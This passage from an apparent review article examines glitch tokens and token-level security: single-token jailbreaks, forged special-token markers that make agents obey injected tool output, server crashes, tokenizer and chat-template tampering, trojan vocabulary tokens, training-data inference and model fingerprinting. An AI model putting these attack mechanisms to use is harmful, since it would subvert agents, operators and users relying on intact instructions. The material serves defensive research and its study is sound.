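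Lin and colleagues provide an even closer comparison, because they added only one token and also reported the rate without it. They found the effect by accident, when an error in another experiment added a stray space to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. They then tested eight families of open models on 100 harmful requests. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of answers they counted as harmful.

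| Model | Nothing added | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

The effect of the added space is the increase over the baseline in the first column. Falcon complied with 84% of the requests with the space, but it already complied with 73% without it. Vicuna's rate, by contrast, is almost entirely due to the space.

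Spaces are common, but a space seldom forms its own token because tokenizers usually merge it with the following word. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 web documents through the models' tokenizers and found that the single-space token most often came before a number. With the extra space in place, many models therefore began their answer with a number, as if starting a list, and an answer that begins as a list of steps is unlikely to be a refusal. The two Llama models that resisted had apparently learned to handle a space at that point. A version of Vicuna that the researchers trained on examples with the extra space complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 99% for a version trained on the same examples without it.

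The experiment supports the idea that a single token can stop a model from refusing, but the token doesn't have to be under-trained. The effect may depend on the kind of text that usually follows the token. The same could be true of some glitch tokens, whose few appearances in training were often in code, log files or spam, text that doesn't contain refusals.

Most attackers couldn't easily use Lin and colleagues' method, because the user of a commercial chatbot can't normally edit the chat template. They present the change as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. In a manual check of 80 answers, 74 fitted that label, and most of the other six were harmless, nonsensical or refusals in another language. Some other characters produced more gibberish than the space did.

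Few security testers seem to see glitch tokens mainly as a jailbreak. The program garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test with 100 suspected glitch tokens but leaves it off by default. The test's documentation describes the problem as unstable behaviour and failure to repeat the tokens, and does not mention harmful answers.

### The argument from automatic attacks

The main counterargument is that automatic searches have selected glitch tokens without being designed to look for them. In early 2024, Geiping and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the changes that bring a model closer to a chosen output. These outputs included insults, false statements, disclosures of hidden instructions, and harmful help. Several glitch tokens appeared repeatedly in the strings found for the 7B chat version of Llama 2.

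Geiping and colleagues took this as a sign that the tokens help bypass a model's intended behaviour. The search had no information about which tokens were under-trained, so it can't have selected them for that reason. This matters to defenders even if no human attacker would think of using such a string.

The frequency of glitch tokens in successful strings does not show that the attacks depended on them, because the researchers did not remove them to see whether the attacks still worked. Their searches also succeeded using only punctuation and other non-alphabetic tokens, and they saw no evidence that any of the strategies they observed was necessary. Many of the attacks worked by making the model treat its input as program code. The recurring glitch tokens included names from web pages and software, so they may have helped because they suggested code, not because they were under-trained.

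By contrast, a search by Lin and colleagues gave no sign that glitch tokens are especially effective on their own. They searched for the single token most effective at eliciting harmful answers from Vicuna-7B, which uses the same tokenizer as Llama 2. The search could choose any token in the vocabulary, but the five it picked most often were ordinary letters and punctuation marks. Adding one of these raised the share of harmful answers from 3% to between 12% and 81%. The search was unstable and could have missed better tokens.

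This also helps explain why vauban excludes tokens that Geiping and colleagues' search kept using. Their strings were often dozens or hundreds of tokens long, so one confusing token may disrupt a model without ruining its answer, particularly if the rest of the string steers it towards the target. A very small model given one of the worst tokens has no such string to steer it.

Moderation systems could be a more serious weak point than chatbots. If a glitch token disrupts only the filter, the chatbot can still process the request and answer coherently, so the objection about garbled output no longer applies. The attack would still fail if the chatbot refused, but companies use filters because refusal training sometimes fails. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* includes moderation systems among the affected products. Separate rates for each system, with and without the tokens, would show the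 practical risk better than the 96% average.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

A convincing test would send the same harmful requests to each model in several versions that differ in only one respect.

| Version of the request | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | How often the model gives an unsafe answer anyway |
| A harmless rare word made of well-trained tokens | Whether any odd insertion distracts the model |
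| A glitch token | The total effect of adding the token |
| The same characters as the glitch token, in working tokens | How much of the effect comes from the token itself |
| An ordinary word split in an unusual way | Whether unusual splits change refusals by themselves |
| A rewording by a well-known method, with no glitch token | Whether an attacker gains anything from glitch tokens |

Each version would need the same number of attempts, since a method that gets thirteen tries will look better than one that gets a single try. The researchers would report results for random tokens, which indicate a glitch token's average effect, separately from results for selected tokens, which show what an attacker can achieve. They would test the selected tokens on requests not used to choose them.

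The models would also have to finish their answers. Judges who don't know which version they are looking at could then rate separately whether the model refused and whether its answer would help someone cause harm. If they rated only refusal, nonsense could count as a successful attack. Testers should also run the same versions through moderation systems and record whether the chatbot still understands what the filter let through.

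Such an experiment would need about 500 requests per version on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe-output rate from 6% to 11%. Testing six versions on three models would take about 9,000 answers, fewer than the 15,000 that the safety test in *GlitchPatch* required for its five conditions.

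## Crashes, special tokens and tampered vocabularies

Security researchers have used tokens to crash servers, hijack agents and change what users see of a model's output. None of these attacks requires a token that the model failed to learn, so they are not strong evidence that glitch tokens are dangerous. The attacks have different causes, and each requires the attacker to have different access.

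| What happens | What the attacker must be able to do | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys a forged message | Put text where the model will read it, such as on a web page | The tokenizer turns ordinary text into a control signal |
| The software that runs a model crashes | Send a message | The software acts on a control signal typed by a user |
| The model's output changes before it reaches the user | Alter the tokenizer's file before the operator loads it | The file links a token to the wrong text |
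| A token takes over a model's replies | Publish a vocabulary that someone else adds to their own model | The method for combining vocabularies gives the token a harmful embedding |
| A model answers a request it would normally refuse | Pass token numbers directly to the model | Safety training centres on the usual way of splitting text |

The last row refers to work by Geh and colleagues, who weakened refusals by splitting the text of requests into valid tokens in unusual ways. This method doesn't need glitch tokens, because the tokens can all be ordinary, well-trained ones.

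### Special tokens work because the model knows them

A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of token numbers. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends and whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool such as a web search. Normally the developer's software inserts them. But every special token has a written form, and many tokenizers convert that string into the real token wherever it appears. If a web page contains these strings, the model can then process text from the page as a new message from the user. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024) in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, compared this to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

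*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded open chat models, and all of them converted markers typed as text into real marker tokens. A common setting is supposed to prevent this, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it switched on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many developers leave out the markers around tool results and reasoning.

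Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the real token adds to an attack. They hid a harmful instruction in a tool's output and checked whether the agent carried it out. The forged markers reached the model as special tokens in one version and as ordinary tokens spelling the same characters in another. A third version used plain words such as "System:" instead. The table shows the percentage of 400 attacks that succeeded.

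| Model | Plain words | Forged markers as ordinary tokens | Forged markers as special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 98.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 85.0 |

The extra input length from splitting the markers doesn't explain the difference. When Zhan and colleagues kept the special tokens and split other words to add the same number of tokens, the success rate changed by less than two points. Qwen3-8B is an exception because it can often recognize the forged message from its text while reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, splitting the markers lowered the success rate by about 50 points.

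Splitting a special token weakens the attack because the single token's embedding has a strong learned meaning. Glitch tokens showed the reverse pattern in reliability tests by Tang and colleagues, where splitting them helped the models. In all three pairs of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to special tokens than the untuned version, so more training makes these tokens more useful to an attacker.

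The real token doesn't always matter this much. In longer agent tasks, it raised the attack success rate against two Qwen models by only 7 to 10 points. Yang and colleagues found that when the developer's instructions only described the task, a forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time with real markers and 92.8% without them. The markers mattered much more when the instructions also told the model to treat the user's text as data. In that case, a plain injected command worked on Llama-3.1-8B only 4.1% of the time, while a forged message worked 98.3% of the time with real markers and 50% without them.

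Blocking the real tokens therefore helps but is not enough. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that text resembling a special token often fools models even when the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text.

Special tokens can also cause accidental failures that look like those of glitch tokens. Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, count or edit special-token markers in a block of text, as someone writing about chat software might. The models got 8.5% of these tasks right, partly because writing a marker can end the model's reply. With a tokenizer that kept typed markers as ordinary text, they got 59.9% right. A user who sees a model fail to repeat a string could easily suspect an under-trained token when the token is very well trained.

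### Messages that crash the server

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, that special tokens in a text message can crash the software that runs a model. One copy of this software often serves hundreds of people, so a single message can interrupt the service for all of them.

The explained crashes involve models that accept images or video. In these models, special tokens mark the place of each attached item, and the software looks up the item's data when it finds one. If the token came from typed text, there is no data to look up, and a program that doesn't check for this can fail. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the error occurs while the software prepares the input, before the model processes it, so the quality of the token's embedding makes no difference.

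Ding and colleagues found problems in six such programs and on several cloud platforms. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the developers of vLLM had fixed theirs by the time of the talk. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's TGI had not responded. MLX's developers did not consider the problem a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as something users could only do to themselves.

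The fix in vLLM may have been incomplete at first. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and lists versions from 0.6.1 to just before 0.20.0 as affected. It rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10 because an attacker could stop the service but not read or change data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the record a day later and had recorded no exploitation by then.

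Ding and colleagues also looked for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations. They found none, but they tested the systems only from the outside and think the question needs more research. They estimate that almost no open models use the built-in protection against typed special tokens, and report that serving software would not start when this protection was switched on.

### Tokenizer files that change the output

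A model outputs a series of token numbers, which the tokenizer converts into text using its vocabulary file. If someone changes the text for one number in that file, the model still chooses the same number, but the user sees different text. For example, if someone changed "tan" to "ban" in the toy vocabulary from the first section, the user would see "ban" whenever the model chose "tan".

Divyanshu (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this in *Tokenizer Tampering* with models that control other software. Changing a single vocabulary entry, without altering the model's weights, was enough to redirect web addresses, replace a command or add an action the user had not requested. The method worked with three common file formats. A tampered entry can also spread to other models, because further training does not rebuild the vocabulary.

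The attacker has to change the file before the operator loads it, either by publishing a tampered copy of a model or by gaining access to the operator's computer. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* adds that access to the folder with the temporary copy is enough. It also describes changes to the input that can make a model read "allow" where the user wrote "deny". Someone who can only type into a chatbot can't make any of these changes.

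An under-trained token would be a poor choice for tampering with output, because the attack needs a token that the model writes often and in predictable places, and models almost never write under-trained ones. A scan of the embeddings would not find the tampering, since the embeddings are intact. Land and Bartolo's check for unreachable tokens might catch some altered entries, if the new text no longer converts back to the same token number. Comparing the file with the developer's original is more reliable, and Divyanshu recommends digital signatures that cover the whole model package.

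The chat template in a model package needs checking as well as the tokenizer's file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a similar attack through the template, and the altered templates passed the automatic security scans of the largest site for sharing open models.

### Tokens built to disrupt another model

Another supply-chain attack uses a token that does nothing in the model it comes with. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, first released as *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*. The attack targets developers who combine models with different vocabularies, often by copying tokens from one model, the donor, into another, the base. Each copied token also needs an embedding in the base, and the two models' embeddings are not interchangeable.

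Common tools solve this with the tokens that both models share. They first express the new token's donor embedding $x_d$ as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings $a_j$ for the shared tokens. They then apply the same weights $\beta_j$ to the base's embeddings $b_j$ for those tokens:

$$x_d \approx \sum_j \beta_j a_j, \qquad \hat{x}_b = \sum_j \beta_j b_j$$

The result $\hat{x}_b$ becomes the token's embedding in the base. This works well if the shared tokens have similar relationships in both models, but they may not. Suppose two shared tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. With weights of 1 and −1, the new token's embedding is (0, −0.1) in the donor and (1, −1) in the base, about fourteen times as long. In real models, the embedding's direction matters as well as its length, and the same mismatch can make the base constantly output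 a token that the donor never outputs.

Liu and colleagues tested all 20 donor–base pairs among five small models. In ten pairs, the engineered token appeared in at least half of the base's replies to one or more sets of prompts, but in no more than 5% of the donor's replies to any set. They also used one Gemma donor to attack 13 base models, with a different engineered token for each. In ten of those models, the token appeared in more than 68% of replies on average. The base repeated the token endlessly or inserted an insult or a hidden tag into otherwise readable answers, depending on the pair and the text the attacker chose for the token.

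The attacker only needs to add one vocabulary entry and its embedding to the donor. But the attack works only if a developer then uses a suitable tool to copy the donor's vocabulary into a base model that the attacker anticipated. It doesn't affect someone who uses the donor on its own.

Of these cases, the engineered token most resembles a glitch token, because it never occurred in the donor's training text and the donor almost never writes it. But its embedding was carefully designed rather than neglected. Land and Bartolo's scanner missed it in all 20 pairs, so a clean scan for under-trained tokens does not show that a vocabulary is safe. Further training of the combined model suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the new training text. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing how often each token appears in the model's replies before and after the vocabularies are combined.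 An auditor who checks only whether the vocabulary has grown could miss a token that occupies an existing reserved entry, so unused entries can matter for security even if no user ever triggers them.

### What these findings imply about glitch tokens

For people who consider tokens a security problem, these results are a good reason to review how a product handles them. The software has to separate control signals from user text, and operators have to know where their vocabulary files came from. Checks limited to malicious code or altered weights can miss both problems. Searching for under-trained tokens during the review could take little extra work, since the same engineers would be examining the same files. Land and Bartolo also advise developers to consider how they handle special tokens in user input.

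Sceptics can reply that training every token in the vocabulary thoroughly would not stop typed special tokens from crashing the server or a tampered file from changing a command. Conversely, a product that blocks typed special tokens and verifies its files may still confuse "fortawesome" with a game. Crashes and tampering therefore don't show whether accidental under-trained tokens are a weak point or harmless, which has to be judged from the tests of reliability and the unsafe-output rates.

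The two kinds of token may be linked. DeepSeek's r1 sometimes mistook " Nameeee" for a control marker, and Land and Bartolo report that "頃" appeared to make GPT-4o write its end-of-text token. Work by Zhan and colleagues suggests how an ordinary token could have such an effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the embeddings of the forged special tokens with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, and the attack worked as well as before. When they blocked special tokens and searched for substitutes, ordinary tokens with similar embeddings worked best in three of four models.

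If some of these neighbours are under-trained, a glitch token could pass for a control signal even in software that blocks the real ones. Researchers could test this by measuring how well trained the neighbours are. But well-trained neighbours can also pass for control signals, so repairing glitch tokens might not fix the problem.

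## What glitch tokens reveal about hidden models and training data

A model's mistakes on particular strings can reveal things its developer wanted to keep secret. How a model handles a string depends on its vocabulary and its training text, and most companies disclose little about the text. Outsiders have used glitch tokens to infer what text OpenAI's models were trained on, and have used token counts to work out which company made an anonymous model.

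### Inferring training text from recognized tokens

OpenAI does not disclose the sources of GPT-5's training text, but its open-weight gpt-oss models share GPT-5's tokenizer. In September 2025, a researcher used the gpt-oss models to find test strings for GPT-5. The researcher picked about 50 Chinese tokens whose embedding vectors in gpt-oss were unusually long, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites. The researcher then asked five models (GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and both gpt-oss models) to translate each token into English and name its language, four times per token.

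The researcher took a correct answer as a sign that the string was in the training text, since a model can learn a token's meaning only from training. Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time, 19 wrong every time and 12 right only some of the time. The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained its models on phrases from adult websites. This was surprising because it is usually considered impractical to find out whether a commercial model was trained on a particular text.

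A recognized token doesn't reveal where the model saw the string. The researcher suspected the code-sharing site GitHub because it hosts spam pages containing these phrases and lists of phrases for moderators to block. Strings with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct answers, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.448, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correlation doesn't prove that the text came from GitHub, since a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too. GitHub also hosts complaints about these tokens, so GPT-5 may have learned some of them from people discussing the fault.

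Failures are harder to interpret. The researcher took them as a sign that a string was probably absent from training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, suggest instead that the models saw such strings early in training but not in later stages. They found a news page in an open dataset with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times at its top and bottom. A model that reads many such pages would learn which spam phrases occur together but not what they mean. This would explain why GPT models often answer one spam phrase with another.

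In the September results, one gambling phrase is listed twice, probably as two tokens that differ only by a leading space. GPT-5 translated one correctly in two or three of four attempts and the other in none. As with "fortawesome", failing on one token doesn't mean the model never saw the string.

Some readers questioned whether the finding mattered, since everybody knows that AI companies collect text from all over the internet. Another replied that companies usually filter out such material, so the strings show that the filters could be better. A third doubted that stricter filtering would help, because a model that has never seen offensive language may be worse at judging it. Another objection was that embedding length is an unreliable guide to training. This weakens conclusions drawn from the lengths alone, but the translations are separate evidence.

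### Estimates from the vocabulary

A published vocabulary contains clues even if nobody queries the model. BPE merges the most common pairs first, so a token's number roughly indicates how common its string was in the tokenizer's training text. Zhang and colleagues built tokenizers from open datasets and fitted a curve to the frequency $F$ of token number $i$:

$$F(i) \approx e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

With $b = -1$, for example, token 1,000 would be ten times as common as token 10,000. In a test on mC4, an open collection of web text, the method gave an estimate that 3.13% of the Chinese text was spam or similar material, compared with a true figure of 2.14%.

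In the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with GPT-5, experts classed 773 (46.6%) of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters as gambling, pornography or other unwanted content. The share was 1% in Qwen's vocabulary and zero in GPT-4's. These percentages describe the vocabulary, not the training text. Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate and built a new tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946.

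One of their comparisons is misleading, however. They report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello" (token 188,633), but the two token numbers are so close that the curve gives nearly equal frequencies. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from weighting tokens by length, since the name takes up 15 bytes and the greeting 6.

A more basic problem is that a vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, not necessarily the text used to train the model. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) reports errors as low as 3% with a similar method but notes that the two texts may differ. Glitch tokens often result from this difference. Finding out what the model learned requires examining its behaviour or weights.

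Evidence from weights can be ambiguous too. Among Gemma-2-2B's output embeddings, Miyashita found a tight cluster of English words spelled with the long s, a letter form that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on many digitized old documents. But the output embeddings of unused tokens also cluster together, so the model may have rarely seen these spellings. Asking the model to repeat them would help settle the question.

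### Identifying anonymous models

Companies sometimes test an unreleased model under a made-up name on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Customers have good reason to want to know who provides such a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the unnamed provider of one such model, Ox Alpha, kept every prompt.

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, Świstak (2026) put this question to a range of models. A Qwen model claimed to be Claude, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan claimed to be Gemini.

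Token counts are more useful, and most providers report them for each request because they charge by the token. A tester sends "hello", then "hello elephant", and subtracts the first count from the second. Any hidden instructions add the same number to both, so the difference is the number of tokens in the added text. The tester repeats this for many strings and compares the results with those of published tokenizers.

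*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) applied this method to Pony Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared in February 2026. The model's counts matched the tokenizer of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 16 of 17 strings. Qwen2.5 was next with 11. Six of the strings gave the same count with all four candidate tokenizers, so only the other 11 could help tell them apart. GLM-4 matched ten of those and Qwen2.5 matched five. The match pointed to the right company, since Pony Alpha was an early version of Z.AI's GLM-5, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*.

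Ox Alpha followed on 20 August. 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a user's test of ten models with 11 strings. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM's on all 11 strings and matched no other company's models on more than four. One string of digits took 29 tokens in both Ox Alpha and GLM but 98 in DeepSeek. 李, in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*, reports a separate test by the researcher Ben Davis, in which Ox Alpha's token counts for 25 prompts matched GLM-5.3's except for a constant difference of 75. Davis was "99% certain" that the model was a GLM, mainly because it also used the same number of tokens as one of Z.AI's video models on four test videos.

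Some people wrongly suspected that Ox Alpha came from Xiaomi, partly because a reported tokenizer error in it was said to fit Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 model. On 26 August, Z.AI announced that Ox Alpha was its new GLM-5.3-Flash.

### A shared tokenizer is not a shared model

These two successes don't show how often the method fails. Chen (2026) measured this in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* by comparing pairs of models on 30 texts. Each pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference between the two models' token counts. If one model counts 10, 14 and 20 tokens for three texts and the other counts 85, 89 and 95, the difference is always 75 and the score is 1.

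Chen used 12 pairs of models to choose a cut-off, and it perfectly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Chen could judge only six of 12 new pairs because of rate limits, missing counts and account restrictions. The test correctly identified both unrelated pairs but missed two of the four related ones, one of which was a pair of DeepSeek V4 versions. Models in one family can differ in their tokenizer or in the hidden text around a message, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a common maker.

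A perfect match doesn't identify the exact model either. GLM-5.3-Flash, formerly Ox Alpha, got a perfect score of 1 against the older GLM-5.2. A match can also point to the wrong company, because developers reuse each other's tokenizers, as OLMo's did with GPT-NeoX's. A dishonest reseller can also report false counts.

Glitches can distinguish models that share a tokenizer, because they also depend on the weights. The 2023 LessWrong post *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* tried to match OpenAI's instruction-following models to their base models. The idea was that an under-trained embedding stays close to its random starting value, so a model and its descendants should make similar mistakes. The author asked each model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", noted how its wrong answer began, and checked how likely each base model was to begin the same way.

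| Instruction-following model | Answer begins with | Best-matching base model | Probability in that model | Highest in any other base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | ada | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | An | babbage | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | Go | curie | 2.8% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | code-davinci-002 | 32.0% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | code-davinci-002 | 32.7% | 0.06% |

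The last three matches are clear, and the last two agree with what was already known about those models. The match for text-ada-001 is weak, and two further models had no convincing match. The author changed the wording of the prompt between models, which makes chance matches more likely. One commenter asked for error rates measured on models of known origin.

Not every method for comparing models uses glitch tokens. *TokenPrint* (2026), which traces a model's origin from its predicted words, discards tokens with unusually long or short output embeddings before comparing models.

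### Under-trained tokens as ownership marks

Developers can also add a glitch on purpose, to recognize copies of their model. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer a secret input of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens with a secret reply of five more. An owner who suspects that a product runs on a copy can send it the input and check for the reply. An unrelated model would almost never reply with such tokens.

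The mark worked in all four models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters. In Llama 2, it still worked after further training on four datasets. Marks made of randomly chosen tokens failed in two of the four models, so the under-trained tokens helped. But each model had only one mark, so the reported 100% success rate means one success per model.

The secret was also poorly protected. Llama 2 gave the reply in response to 5.6% of 500 random token sequences, so someone trying random sequences would see it after about 18 attempts on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the method could search for the input.

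Later work found stronger attacks. *MEraser* (2025) reduced the success rate of these marks from 100% to 0%. A thief may not need to change the model if they can filter its inputs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) blocked the unnatural-looking inputs of another marking method, and even the old GPT-2 worked well as the filter. Cai and colleagues' inputs would probably be just as easy to spot.

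More natural inputs have the opposite weakness. In tests reported in *DNF* (2026), marks triggered by ordinary language disappeared after further training, while all those triggered by rare tokens survived. Rare tokens can therefore help identify a copy whose new owner doesn't know about the mark, but they offer little protection against someone determined to remove it.

### Who gains and who loses

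Developers can't easily avoid losing some secrecy. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that companies publish tokenizers so that customers can check how they are billed, but this also exposes the vocabulary and the order of its merges. Outsiders can also find faults without access to the weights. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) spent $24.39 querying GPT-4 and found 413 major anomalies in its published vocabulary.

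Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, though they let users count tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of the extra cost of processing text in African languages, left both out of its main comparison for this reason. It argues that independent audits are impossible with token counts alone, without the vocabulary. This secrecy also hides information that matters to customers, such as whether speakers of some languages pay more for the same text.

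Customers can use token counts to check, at little cost, what they are buying. According to Świstak, it emerged in September 2026 that some Chinese providers had secretly passed their users' requests on to Anthropic's models. A company could send its provider the same few dozen strings every day and ask for an explanation if the token counts changed. Adding some known glitch tokens would make the check harder to cheat, since a reseller would have to imitate the model's mistakes as well as its counts. Attackers can use the same information, because once they know the tokenizer, they know which glitch tokens to try.

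These methods pose less risk to the people who use the models. They can reveal which company made a model, or that its training data included a phrase common enough to get its own token, but they don't recover private conversations or documents.

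## What repairs achieve and how developers have responded

Developers can prevent most glitch tokens before they train a model, and they can now repair most of the others without retraining the model. The best repair method fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average in the largest comparison so far, which the method's inventors ran. Developers have corrected some faults quickly and carried others over from one model to the next.

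### Prevention before training

The simplest way to prevent glitch tokens is to build the tokenizer from a sample of the model's training text, as GPT-NeoX's developers did. Land and Bartolo found some of the highest counts of them in models whose developers had reused a large existing tokenizer and trained from scratch on different data.

A developer can also run the finished tokenizer over the training text, count how often each token appears, and drop the rare ones before training starts. Some rare tokens need care because BPE uses them to build longer ones. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer makes "tan" from t and "an", so dropping "an" also makes "tan" unreachable. Since the model hasn't been trained yet, it will learn the word as t + a + n, and the only drawback is slightly longer sequences.

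Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to the count for a merge, to stop a single file from creating tokens, as happened with StarCoder2's long Java variable names. They also mention BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges during training. The model then sometimes sees "tan" as t + an, so the fragment "an" gets some training too. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had directly compared BPE-dropout with ordinary BPE on leading models.

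They also advise checking the tokenizer early. Developers can look for unreachable tokens before any training. Scanning a small test model can then show which tokens are rare or missing in its training text, while the tokenizer is still easy to change.

### Why deleting a merge rule does more harm than good

Changing the tokenizer after training is riskier because the model was trained on particular splits. The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that produces the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its parts separate. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tried deleting the rules for all of a model's known glitch tokens at once.

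In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because the model has almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, the repair broke more tokens (about 10,300) than it fixed (about 8,100). It also broke more than it fixed in Qwen3.8-27B.

The damage occurs because tokens share merge rules. For example, without the rule for the glitch token "rastructure", Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer can't build the normal token "Infrastructure", so the word reaches the model as three tokens and fails the tests. The net effect is even worse than the counts show, because "Infrastructure" is far more common than "rastructure".

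Deleting more rules to split the parts further didn't solve the problem. The share of glitch tokens fixed in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 33.14% at the second level and rose to 37.84% at the third. In Qwen3.8-27B it rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. The number of broken normal tokens grew at every level in both models.

A separate program can split only the glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output, leaving the tokenizer unchanged. This avoids damaging normal tokens, so "Infrastructure" remains a single token. But replacing each glitch token with the two tokens last merged to form it fixed only 38% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 42% in Qwen3.8-27B. A better repair has to find a good split for each token individually or change how the model handles the original token.

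### Repairs inside the model

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a glitch token's embedding without training. The version they later used for comparison mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries proportions in steps of a tenth, and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly. Because the neighbours' embeddings represent other strings, the mixture may contain little information about how the glitch token is spelled. If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also affects how likely the model is to produce the token.

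GlitchProber acts later, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its internal units (neurons) produce while it processes text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, found that the activations for glitch and normal tokens differ most in the later layers. Their method takes a sample of normal tokens and looks for neurons that are active for over 99% of them, and for neurons that are inactive for all of them. When a glitch token comes in, it adjusts each such neuron's activation $a_i$:

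$$a_i \to a_i + \beta \;\;\text{(normally active)}, \qquad a_i \to a_i / \alpha \;\;\text{(normally inactive)}$$

The size of the adjustments depends on how much glitch tokens' activations typically differ from normal ones. In Llama 2 7B, the method adjusts activations in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

Across five older models, GlitchProber repaired 50.06% of the tokens that had failed a repetition test. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1.5$ for every model, it repaired 36.79%. Such general adjustments can't supply information about which string a token stands for, so when they work, the model must already have had that information but been unable to use it.

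GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component instead. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, attach it to some of the model's weight tables, again in the later layers. With their settings, each table $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \lambda A B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two narrow tables that together hold far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million numbers, and $A$ and $B$ would contain 8,000. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues train only $A$ and $B$, on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers, so this repair can teach the model strings it never learned.

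Training the whole model on such examples can damage it badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 repetition questions, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about the same as guessing among four options. GlitchProber lowered the score to 41.7%. When Fan and colleagues fully trained the same model on their own examples, its score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the harm depends heavily on how the training is done.

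GlitchCleaner had little effect on benchmark scores on average, but some individual scores rose and others fell. Gemma 2B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, while its MMLU score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%. If the switch works as described, it can only have changed answers to questions that contain a glitch token. That could plausibly account for Gemma 2B's changes, since Fan and colleagues counted 29,831 glitch tokens in the model.

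### Replacing the token with others that spell the same text

GlitchPatch leaves the model and the tokenizer unchanged. It prepares a list of replacements in advance. When a glitch token appears in the tokenizer's output, GlitchPatch replaces it with an equivalent sequence of normal tokens before the input reaches the model.

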